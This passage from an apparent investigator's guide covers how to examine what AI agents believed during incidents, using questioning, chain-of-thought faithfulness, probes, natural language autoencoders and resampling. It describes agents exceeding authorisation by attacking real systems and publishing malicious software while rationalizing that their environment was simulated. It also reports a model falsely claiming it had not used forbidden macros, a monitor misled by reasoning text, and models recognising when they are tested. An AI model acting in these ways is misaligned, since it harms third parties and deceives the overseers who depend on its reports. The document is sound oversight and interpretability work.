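The changes after compaction need a different explanation, because compaction changed the model's context but not the internet. The first summary may have recorded the simulation as an established fact, and the second may have left more room for doubt. Comparing the two summaries could test this. In any long run, an investigator should ask the same question before and after each compaction.

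A system can also express a doubt in its reasoning and omit it from its answers. The early version of Opus 4.6 wrote in a few reasoning passages that the computers it had found might be unrelated to the exercise. When Anthropic asked what it was interacting with, it answered that the systems were built for the exercise (79 percent) or were real systems taking part in it (21 percent), but never that they were most likely unrelated.

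### How the question changes the answer

Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often produced a different answer from a specific one such as "Are you connected to the real internet?" Answers also changed with the stated audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note its operators would not read.

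Anthropic suggests that the model holds back such concerns when it writes to people, although it does not consider the effect large. The promise of privacy may also lead the model to infer that it has something to confess. An investigator could test this by making the same promise before asking about a fault that the model clearly did not commit. If the promise makes it confess to that fault more often too, the higher confession rate is no better a guide to what the model believes than the lower rate without the promise.

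Further questions made Mythos 5's answers less consistent. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it first put the probability that its target was real at 5 percent, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 percent.

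Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict, at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. The model may also have had no settled belief and produced a new estimate each time to suit the question.

#### Opus 4.7 and the missing permission

Anthropic paused Opus 4.7's attack on the company with the nearly identical name and asked whether the company was real. The model answered yes in 89 percent of answers and was unsure in the rest. It answered that it was authorised to access the system in 75 percent of answers and was unsure in the rest.

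The model was less confident when the question offered several options. On average, it gave a 47 percent probability that the system belonged to a real company working with the organisers, 27 percent that it was built for the exercise, and 25 percent that it belonged to an unrelated company. A model that estimates a one in four chance that it is attacking an unrelated company has poor grounds for claiming to be authorised.

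Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system. The model conceded in every case that it had no such permission. In one exchange, it had said in its previous answer that there was a 95 percent probability it was authorised.

This does not show that the model had known all along that it lacked permission. The second question may have made it look for a specific grant of permission for the first time and find none. The question also suggested the answer by asking what the model should do if it could not name a grant. An investigator could test how much the wording mattered by putting the same question to a copy whose prompt contains explicit written permission. If that copy also concedes that it lacked permission, the model is deferring to the questioner.

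#### Questions that accuse the model

Anthropic told the research model that it had treated signs of a simulation as decisive and explained away signs of a real internet, then asked whether that was biased. Every answer admitted bias at least in part, 60 percent admitted it fully, and 28 percent also concluded that the environment was real. An accusation like this contains the investigator's interpretation, so the model's agreement is weak evidence.

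The rate of agreement also depends on the model. Just after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it admitted bias in about 23 percent of answers. When Anthropic gave the same transcript to Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, they admitted bias in nearly all of their answers. The newer models may be more candid, but they were also judging another model's reasoning, which may be easier to criticise than their own.

Hypothetical questions have a different weakness, because a model can say what it would do if a target were real without revealing whether it thinks the target is real. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those 225 it carried on with the task. It usually justified continuing by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do. Carrying on did not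 contradict its answer, which applied only if the model knew the target was real.

### Showing each piece of evidence to a fresh copy

The third procedure tests whether the model could recognise the evidence at all. The investigator shows each tool result from the transcript, on its own, to a new copy of the same model. The copy judges whether the result comes from a real or a simulated system.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79 percent of the tool results from its incident to be evidence of a real system, compared with about 1 percent in the original reasoning. For the research model's deliberation, the figures were 66 percent and 31 percent. Anthropic concludes that each run's context biased how the model interpreted what it found.

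The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic asked the fresh copies directly, while the original models wrote about the question only when it came up. This explains only part of the difference. Even without the steps where it took no position, Mythos 5 labelled under 2 percent of the evidence as real in its reasoning. The same exclusion raises the research model's figure from 31 to 33 percent.

The fresh copies also had not read the false statement about internet access, and that statement would lead even an unbiased model to judge some results differently. To test for this, a third group of copies could be shown each tool result together with the original prompt. The prompt would explain little of the difference if this group judged 75 percent of the results to be real, and most of it if the group judged only 10 percent to be real. The assessment does not report such a test.

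It also does not report how often fresh copies mistake simulated results for real ones. If they judged 70 percent of the results from a properly closed exercise to be real, a verdict of "real" would be only about 1.1 times (79/70) as likely for a real system as for a simulated one. If they made that mistake 10 percent of the time, the verdict would be about 8 times as likely for a real system.

The 79 percent figure still makes it unlikely that Mythos 5 lacked knowledge of what a real website or security certificate looks like. In most cases, it had the knowledge and information it needed, but in its reasoning during the run it did not reach the conclusion that a fresh copy reached.

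### Whether reasoning text reflects what drives the output

Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information in the prompt reaching the answer through the written reasoning. If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the reasoning can look complete but omit what caused the answer.

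There is good evidence that a model's reasoning text can misrepresent how it reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments published in 2023 and 2025 that put a hint in the prompt and found that models often followed it without mentioning it. It also cites 2026 work on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation, which found that the model sometimes invented plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

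Emmons and colleagues (2025) argue for relying on reasoning text when a task is difficult enough to force a model to write down its intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument. The earlier failures, they say, involved questions that the models could answer without reasoning, so the text could be a justification added afterwards. If a model needs the reasoning to reach its answer, the text should reveal much more. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors reading the reasoning of advanced models reliably caught the models cheating on coding tasks. Longer reasoning also tends to reveal more, according to research cited in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

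#### Omissions in reasoning that the model needed

Bürger and colleagues tested the argument on tasks where the models needed their reasoning. In one of these, a model had to diagnose thyroid conditions from a patient's details. The researchers removed one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis. If $p_1$ is the rate of correct answers with the detail and $p_0$ the rate without it, then the detail must have influenced at least a share

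$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers. Suppose the model is right in 50 of 100 runs with the detail and in 40 without it. The detail then influenced at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20 percent. If the reasoning uses the detail in only one of those 50, it omits the influence in most of the cases where it mattered.

The researchers counted reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly without it. They also considered only patients for whom a detail, either the patient's sex or a record of a query about the hormone thyroxine, raised the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. In these cases, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers on average, and the thyroxine record influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never used either detail.

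The tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to a model like Mythos 5. The method also cannot identify which individual answers the detail influenced. Bürger and colleagues expect reasoning text to become reliable when a model has to devote many consecutive steps to a matter, but they have not tested this. If they are right, the research model's 50,000 tokens of deliberation about the internet are better evidence of its belief than Mythos 5's passing remarks about a simulation.

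The result means that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that affected its behaviour. Mythos 5 cited unfamiliar certificate authorities and the year 2026 as signs of a simulation, but the prompt's denial of internet access may have mattered more. *Position* (2026) describes checking such cases by changing the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies.

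Asking for a fuller explanation may not help. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a test on 100 examples in which the model DeepSeek-V3.2 had to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote an average of 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but the measured necessity of the steps rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 percent.

Training can also make reasoning text less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways this could happen, including penalising a model during training for what a monitor finds in its reasoning and accidentally using the reasoning in grading. An investigator should therefore ask the developer whether either happened with the model.

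Reasoning text often leaves things out, so the lack of a stated doubt is weak evidence that the model had none. A remark that counts against what the model goes on to do deserves more weight, because it is harder to explain as a justification. For example, Mythos 5's remark about PyPI's sign-up check shows that it had at least considered that the internet might be real. Its many statements that the internet was simulated deserve less weight, because they all made it easier to continue.

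### The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled

Reasoning text can mislead a reviewer even when it is complete. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's claims of a simulation combined a Claude model, given written instructions, with a second filtering stage. It flagged about 1 percent of the actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

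The higher rate does not prove that a monitor works better without reasoning text. Security exercises consist largely of attacks, and the assessment does not report how many actions the monitor would flag in a harmless exercise without access to the reasoning.

The monitor caught the research model's incident, but Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed the incident if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. The actions and tool results alone did not trigger the monitor, perhaps because they did not make clear that anyone had been harmed.

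*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work. Two of these are that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks and that the monitor catches the harm. In the Mythos 5 case, the monitor had the reasoning and still missed the harm. A practical response is to review each transcript twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and have a person examine the steps where the two reviews differ.

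### Rules for questioning a model

An investigator may want to know whether the online shop's agent mistook the live database for the test copy. The first question should be neutral and mention neither database, for example "What system are you connected to, and how do you know?" A question such as "Did you realise these were live orders?" gives the model a fact it may have lacked. Once that fact is in the context, it can affect every later answer, so each new question should go to a new copy restarted from the same step.

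The investigator should try several wordings, including opposite ones, by asking some copies of the model "Is this the production database?" and others "Is this the test copy?" If 60 percent answer yes to each question, the total is 120 percent, even though the database cannot be both. The model is then partly agreeing with whatever the question suggests.

Each wording needs many samples, taken at many points in the run. Anthropic notes that additional answers from the same point add little, because they tend to resemble one another. If there are $k$ points with $m$ answers each, and the correlation between answers from the same point is $\rho$, then the sample is worth only about

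$$n = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, 50 answers at each of 20 points are worth about 39 independent ones. The same thousand answers spread over 50 points are worth about 95.

Finally, the investigator should compare the model's answers before and after the important evidence arrived, before and after each compaction, and between the failed run and a similar run in which the agent really was on the test copy. If the model answers "production" 30 percent of the time for the failed run and 28 percent for the run on the test copy, its answers provide almost no evidence of which database it believed it was using.

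## Reading belief from a model's internal activations

A model's answers can change with the wording of a question, so an investigator may prefer to look for its belief in its internal activations. An investigator who has the exact context and model version can recompute the activations for any step of a failed run. But activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers for each token, and the methods for interpreting them also produce errors.

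### How a linear probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one particular fact from a model's activations. In the usual set-up, which *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) describes, researchers label a set of texts, run the language model on them, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations alone.

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the online shop's agent took the live database for the test copy. They collect a thousand transcripts in which the context makes clear which database the agent is using, and label each one 1 for production or 0 for the test copy. They run the model on each transcript and save the activations from one layer at the last token before the agent's next command. These form a list of numbers, $h$. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into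 a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. For example, if there are only three activations, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, and $w = (1.5, 0.5, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, then the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is 1.5 and the score is 0.82, so the probe classifies the database as production.

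The investigator then applies the probe to the step where the agent deleted the tables. A score of 0.03 would suggest that the model represented the database as the test copy. The score would not show which database was really there, since the context, and therefore the activations, would have been the same either way.

A probe produces a score even when the model represents nothing about the question, so the investigator should also run it on transcripts unrelated to databases. If it often gives 0.03 there too, the low score at the deletion is not evidence of what the model believed.

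A probe's result also depends on which token's activations it reads. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on texts in which objects move between boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not read the contents of all the boxes from the activations at the final token. The information may be spread over earlier tokens, or the model may work out a box's contents only when a prediction requires them. A probe's failure at one token is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact.

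### Controls for what the probe has learned

A linear probe's high score on its training examples is weak evidence that it detects what the model believes. If each token has 5,120 activations, a probe can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples, including a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on examples they left out of training, but a probe that has learned the wrong thing may score well on those too.

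*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a probe that appeared to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Its training set included sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, about as good as guessing. This happened even when the probe had some training on other negated sentences.

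The investigator should therefore hold out whole topics or kinds of sentence. For the shop, they could train the probe on transcripts about orders and test it on transcripts about payroll. If accuracy falls sharply, the probe has probably learned some feature specific to the order transcripts.

*Control labels* test for memorisation. The investigator tosses a coin for each server name, gives every transcript with that name the same random label, and trains a second probe on those labels. If the real probe is right on 92 percent of new transcripts and the control probe on 90 percent, the real probe may have memorised which names go with production. If the control probe scores only 55 percent, memorised names are a much less likely explanation.

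Accuracy also depends on how common each answer is. In the box study, researchers trained a separate probe for each of 100 objects. If a box holds two of them, probes that always answer "absent" are right 98 percent of the time. Counting only the objects mentioned in the text reduces this problem, but if there are seven boxes of three objects each, "absent" is still the right answer for any one box for 18 of the 21 objects.

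#### Whether the model uses the fact

A probe may correctly read a fact from activations that have no effect on what the model does. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes conflicting evidence about whether language models keep track of the situation described in simple procedural texts. Probes in earlier research had suggested that they did, but a test based on the models' own predictions suggested that they either did not represent the situation or did not use it.

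The most direct control is to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. For the shop's agent, the investigator could shift the activations in the direction $w$, which raises the probe's score for "production", and let the model continue. If the model then stops or asks the engineer, it probably uses the information the probe detects. But if a shift of the same size in a random direction has the same effect, the disturbance alone might explain the change.

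### Propositional probes

A belief about a situation usually links one thing to another, such as a particular label to a particular server. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) developed a way to read such links from a model's activations. Given the activations for "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", their method should recover both statements.

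The researchers first trained separate probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods. If a text says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, these probes detect both names and both countries, but not who lives where. To match people with countries, the researchers used an earlier finding that an activation can contain two parts added together, one for the word and one that marks what it belongs with. The mark for "Alice" is more similar to the mark for "Laos" than to the mark for "Peru". The method matches each country, occupation or food with the name whose mark is most similar.

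The researchers tested whether the model used these marks by writing texts about three people in three countries and swapping the marks of two names. They changed only 50 of the 5,120 dimensions in each layer. When asked who lived where, the model generally gave the two people each other's countries. Swapping randomly chosen dimensions did not have this effect.

Each text in the main test described two people by country, occupation and favourite food, six facts in all. The researchers built the probes from simple template sentences, then tried them on the same kind of facts rewritten as short stories and translated into Spanish. They compared the probes with asking the model directly. In some runs they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. The table shows the share of texts for which each method got all six facts right.

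| Text | Asking the model | Probes | Asking, told to answer the opposite | Probes, told to answer the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

In ordinary conditions, asking the model was more accurate than probing it. The instruction made the answers much less accurate but barely affected the probes. In another test, Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, and its answers then never matched the facts. The probes got all six statements right for only 9 percent of the texts, but they usually got most of the six right.

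Both tests are fairly easy for a probe, because a model generally needs some representation of the right answer to avoid it. The researchers' third test comes closer to testing for a false belief. They described people whose gender did not fit the stereotype for their occupation and asked the model for each person's gender. Both the model's answers and the probe's readings leaned towards the stereotype, though the probe's did so much less. Part of the error was apparently already in the model's internal representation of the text before it answered.

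The model, Tulu 2 13B, dates from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The method also covered only three kinds of fact (where people live, their jobs and what they like to eat), and these never changed within a text. When a text involved three people, the method could not reliably tell the second from the third.

A more basic limitation for an investigation is that these probes detect what a text states, which a model can represent without accepting it. Even a reader who thinks the sentence "You do not have internet access" is false must have some representation of having no access to understand it. Finding such a representation in Mythos 5 would show that the model had understood its prompt. To show that the model believed the prompt, the investigator would need a probe that gives different results for statements the model accepts and statements it has reason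 to reject.

### Natural language autoencoders

A probe detects only what its designer trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that turns activations into ordinary text, which could mention a belief nobody had thought to look for.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbalizer*, receives the activations for one token and writes a short description. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only that description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close. The researchers measure success as the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers:

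$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}$$

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is perfect. Initial training on summaries of ordinary text gives the two models a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure does not reward the verbalizer for accurate descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had read, and that the rate stayed about the same throughout training. Broad claims about the subject were more often right than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often right than isolated ones. An investigator can use the transcript to check claims about the text, but not claims about what the model believed.

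There is some evidence that the descriptions capture information the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

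In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing computations supported this. Like ispace's lander, the model kept its own estimate despite a conflicting reading, but the model's estimate was right. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

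Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so running it over an entire long transcript is impractical. An investigator should choose which steps to examine before seeing any descriptions. Otherwise, the investigator can easily keep reading until a description supports the explanation they favour.

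### Whether a model thinks it is being tested

Much of the 2026 work on activations is about detecting *evaluation awareness*, a model's belief that it is being tested. Although this belief is usually true during safety tests, it was false in the Mythos 5 incident, at least about the systems the model attacked. Developers worry that a model that recognises a safety test will behave better than it would elsewhere.

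Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts, generated a description for each token, and counted the model as aware of being tested if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model was aware in 16 percent of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26 percent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks. It almost never wrote that it was being tested. In conversations from ordinary users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data, the rate was under 1 percent.

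Counting a transcript on the strength of one description out of 50 makes false alarms more likely. If a description wrongly mentions a test once in 1,000 times, and the errors are independent, then

$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

of transcripts will count as aware by mistake. The low rate for ordinary conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least for conversations. They may be more common for benchmark problems, which look like exam questions whatever the model believes about them. The researchers tried to separate descriptions of a test from descriptions of a question's format, and their automatic grader agreed with people on 97 percent of 186 examples.

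Nobody can check these rates against the model's true belief. The researchers instead made test scenarios more realistic and found that measured awareness fell, as it should if the method works.

Anthropic has also tried changing a model's belief that it is being tested. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of testing in the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and then studied whether suppressing those representations changed the model's behaviour. If a model behaves worse when researchers suppress its representation of being tested, that representation was probably affecting what it did.

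The *Jacobian lens*, another recent method, looks for words the model is disposed to use later in its text. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses and will produce many false positives.

### Signs of doubt in Mythos 5

Anthropic applied two of these methods to the transcript in which Mythos 5 published malicious software and wrote throughout that the internet was simulated. Anthropic wanted to find out whether the activations matched what the model wrote.

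One method, the *template lens*, averages a model's activations just before each occurrence of a word such as "probably" in a large body of text. It then measures how closely the activations at another point resemble this average, called the template. A strong resemblance suggests that the model was in a state that often leads to "probably", even if it wrote something else.

In sentences where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, templates for words of doubt scored high at 11.6 percent of token positions, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. The sentences contained no such words. Anthropic reads this as a possible sign of unexpressed doubt.

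The difference is small. If the control rate is the baseline, about 70 percent of the high scores need no special explanation. The rate might also be higher simply because a sentence about whether the internet is simulated is an interpretation, and people use "probably" more often when interpreting than when describing. Ruling this out would require control sentences that are equally speculative but about something harmless, such as which programming language a website uses.

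The other method was an NLA. Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulated environment in 234 of its actions. For 44 of them, or 19 percent, the NLA's descriptions contained a signal that the environment was real, though the surrounding text contained no doubts about the simulation. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, but the NLA's description mentioned a real one.

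"Real" can mean several things in such a description. A checkout page in an exercise can be real in the sense that it loads and has working buttons. The word may also reflect the verbalizer's own inference rather than Mythos 5's belief. The verbalizer begins as a copy of the model under study, and fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the tool results as coming from real systems. If the activations carried the details of a web page, the verbalizer could have inferred from them that the page was real, even if Mythos 5 had concluded the opposite.

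Counting such signals in a properly closed exercise would help separate these explanations. If 15 percent of actions there carried the same signal, about 35 of the 44 would be unremarkable. If none did, the 44 would be much harder to dismiss.

#### Signals of rationalization

Anthropic also applied NLAs to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 had claimed that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4 percent), the descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalizing, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this phrase may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its environment was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

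For the internal research model, the descriptions suggested rationalization in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued its task. Anthropic found no reliable signal of this when the model acknowledged that its targets were real and stopped. This comparison doesn't exclude the benign reading, because answers in which the model stops contain no argument for continuing. A better comparison would use answers that argue for continuing in an exercise that is actually simulated, where the argument is correct.

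The NLA showed a consistent signal of rationalization at only one point in the research model's reasoning during the incident, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Elsewhere, the activations gave no evidence of a hidden belief that the environment was real, which fits the view that this model was mostly mistaken.

Anthropic calls the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that its statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It gives them some weight because they support the same conclusion as the model's contradictory answers to questions. The NLA and the scoring of words of doubt are not fully independent, since both read the same model's activations. The case would be stronger if the words of doubt scored highest at the same 44 actions where the NLA produced its signal.

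### Standards for calling a representation a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something in a model's activations counts as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | Meaning | Propositional probes | "This is real" signals in Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The method reads true beliefs where the model should have them | High for template sentences, lower for stories | Needs a test on systems known to be real or simulated |
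| Coherence | The beliefs fit together logically and survive rephrasing | Weaker when the same kind of facts appear in a story or in Spanish | Needs a check for the opposite signal at the same steps |
| Uniformity | The same method works across subjects | Shown for three kinds of fact | An NLA can describe any subject but often gets details wrong |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to choose its output | Swapping the marks swaps the model's answers | Needs a change to the signal that alters the model's actions |

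Herrmann and Levinstein justify the accuracy standard by arguing that a method has to work on easy cases before anyone can trust it on disputed ones. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with the assumption that the speaker has true beliefs about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The standard therefore matters even to an investigator, who is usually looking for a false belief. A probe for "this system is real" should first give the right result when the model has clear, undisputed evidence. If the probe then reads "simulated" during an incident on the real internet, that reading is some evidence that the model held a false belief.

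A probe's accuracy alone is too weak to show that it reads belief, because other properties can coincide with the truth. In a set of well-known facts, the true sentences are also the widely believed ones. Real servers and practice servers may differ in how much text they return, and a probe could learn to tell them apart by that difference.

Uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth in the same way across subjects, is partly practical. A model might track truth differently for cities and databases, and an investigator would then need a new method for each subject. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence of such differences. The direction in the activations that marks a true statement seems to differ between positive and negative sentences about cities.

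The use standard is hard to apply because actions depend on goals as well as beliefs. A truthful model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, but they act very differently. If making Mythos 5 represent the internet as real left its actions unchanged, the representation might still be a belief, and the model might simply not care about harm. So before deciding that a representation is unused, the investigator should also look for effects on behaviour that doesn't depend on caring about harm, such as whether the model expects a human to answer its emails.

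Herrmann and Levinstein's standards cover a model's beliefs at one moment and leave open how those beliefs should fit together over time. This matters for agents, whose runs last for hours. If a probe's output changes from "real" to "simulated" between one step and the next without any new information, the model may have had no settled belief, or the probe may be unreliable. The investigator could check whether the probe is unreliable by running it on text in which nothing relevant changes.

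They also accept that language models may have nothing that meets the standards. They think it would then not be very useful to describe the models as having beliefs. An investigator would have to rely instead on the operational test of whether the model behaves differently when its information changes.

### When the model knows more than its operators

An autonomous system can also know something the people overseeing it do not. Suppose the shop's agent runs the nightly backup, and its operators watch a light that turns green whenever the backup program finishes. One night the program finishes but writes an empty file. The agent lists the folder and gets a file size of zero, but the operators see the green light and believe the shop has a backup.

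Finding out what a model knows in such cases is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out the problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. The operators can't simply train a probe to detect whether the backup worked, because they have to supply the labels and know only what the light shows.

Suppose operators label each night's backup a success or failure according to a status light, and the light is right on 990 of 1,000 nights. A probe that tracks whether the backup really worked will disagree with the labels on ten nights and score 99 percent. A probe that tracks whether the light is green will score 100 percent. Training therefore favours the second probe, which repeats what the operators already believe and misses the ten errors they need it to catch.

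Better labels help only if they include nights when the light was wrong. If somebody opens every backup file and corrects the ten labels, the scores switch order, but differ by only one percentage point. The researcher would have to create many more such failures, and could still miss other ways the light can be wrong.

Burns and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to find a probe without labels, so nobody has to know which statements are true. They looked for a probe whose scores for a statement and its negation add up to about 1, as the probabilities of "the backup worked" and "the backup did not work" should. Herrmann and Levinstein object that too many other properties pass the same test.

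NLAs also need no labels for the question being studied. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic instructed it to complete a task without macros, which are small stored programs. The model used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the task, although it had not written this anywhere.

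In a test of this ability, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors then tried to identify the motivation without access to the training data. Anthropic reports that the auditors succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 percent of the time without them.

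An investigator would not need any of these methods for the empty backup, because the file size is in the transcript. The methods matter more when a model's knowledge comes from its training, or from a pattern across thousands of log entries that a person could miss even after reading them all. Operators then have no interpretation of their own to compare with the model's, so they cannot easily tell a correct discovery from a confident mistake.

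## Replaying the decision with the information changed

To test whether a piece of information affected a model's decision, an investigator can put the model back at the moment of decision, change one thing it had been told, and see whether it acts differently. This is more direct than using a probe, which can find a fact in the model's activations without establishing that the model relied on it, or reading the model's written reasons, which may have played no part in the decision. The test is impossible with a pilot, who remembers the flight, but a language model retains nothing from a run beyond the text in its context. An investigator who has that text and the same model version can therefore repeat the decision as often as needed, a method called *resampling*.

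### The procedure

For the agent that deleted the online shop's live orders, the procedure would go like this.

1. Restore the exact context from before the deletion, with the same model version, settings and list of tools.
2. Choose the decision point. Just before the delete command is too late, because by then the agent has already written "This is the test copy" and will tend to act on its own sentence. Just after it listed the tables is better.
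3. Run the unedited transcript many times from that point. If the agent deletes the tables in only 2 runs out of 100, the original deletion was a rare outcome or the restoration is faulty.
4. Change one fact. The investigator adds a line to the list of tables saying that the newest order arrived 40 seconds ago. A control version gets a line of the same length in the same place, saying that the newest order is 14 months old.
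5. Run both versions many times and grade what the agent did, preferably without telling the grader which version each run came from.
6. Compare the rates.

Suppose the agent deletes the tables in 90 of 100 unedited runs, 91 of 100 runs that show the old order, and 12 of 100 that show the recent one. Its decision then depended on which database it appeared to be using, which it could have checked with a single query. If it instead deletes them in 88 of the runs that show the recent order, the investigator has to read those runs to find out whether the agent overlooked the order, explained it away, or understood it and deleted the tables anyway.

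### Why the same input gives different runs

A language model usually samples its output token by token, and one different token early on can change the command, its result and the rest of the run. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) separate this source of variation from several others that people often confuse with it. Their scheme applies to the shop's agent roughly as follows.

| Source of variation | Example | What the investigator can do |
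|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | The agent writes "check" where it had written "delete" | Run many times and average |
| The model's arithmetic | Rounding differs when the server handles other requests at the same time | Control the hardware and software if possible, otherwise average |
| Context | A new search returns a newer settings file | Reuse the saved context |
| Harness | A command times out and the harness retries it | Use the same harness code and settings |
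| Tools and environment | Somebody has since corrected the label | Replay saved results or restore a snapshot |

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, helps check that the restoration works. It is useless for measuring a rate, because every run with the same text and seed should give the same result.

Removing the random draw does not guarantee identical runs either. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs can differ even when the software always picks the most probable token. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. If two tokens are almost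 equally probable, a difference like this can change which one the software picks. If that happened once in 10,000 tokens on average, a run of 50,000 tokens would have a 99 percent chance of departing from the original somewhere.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of an autonomous agent for the claim that this unpredictability is a fundamental limit on reconstruction. The limit applies to the original run, which nobody can be sure of reproducing. Investigators can still measure how often the model does the same thing from the same point.

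### Evidence of reality and Mythos 5

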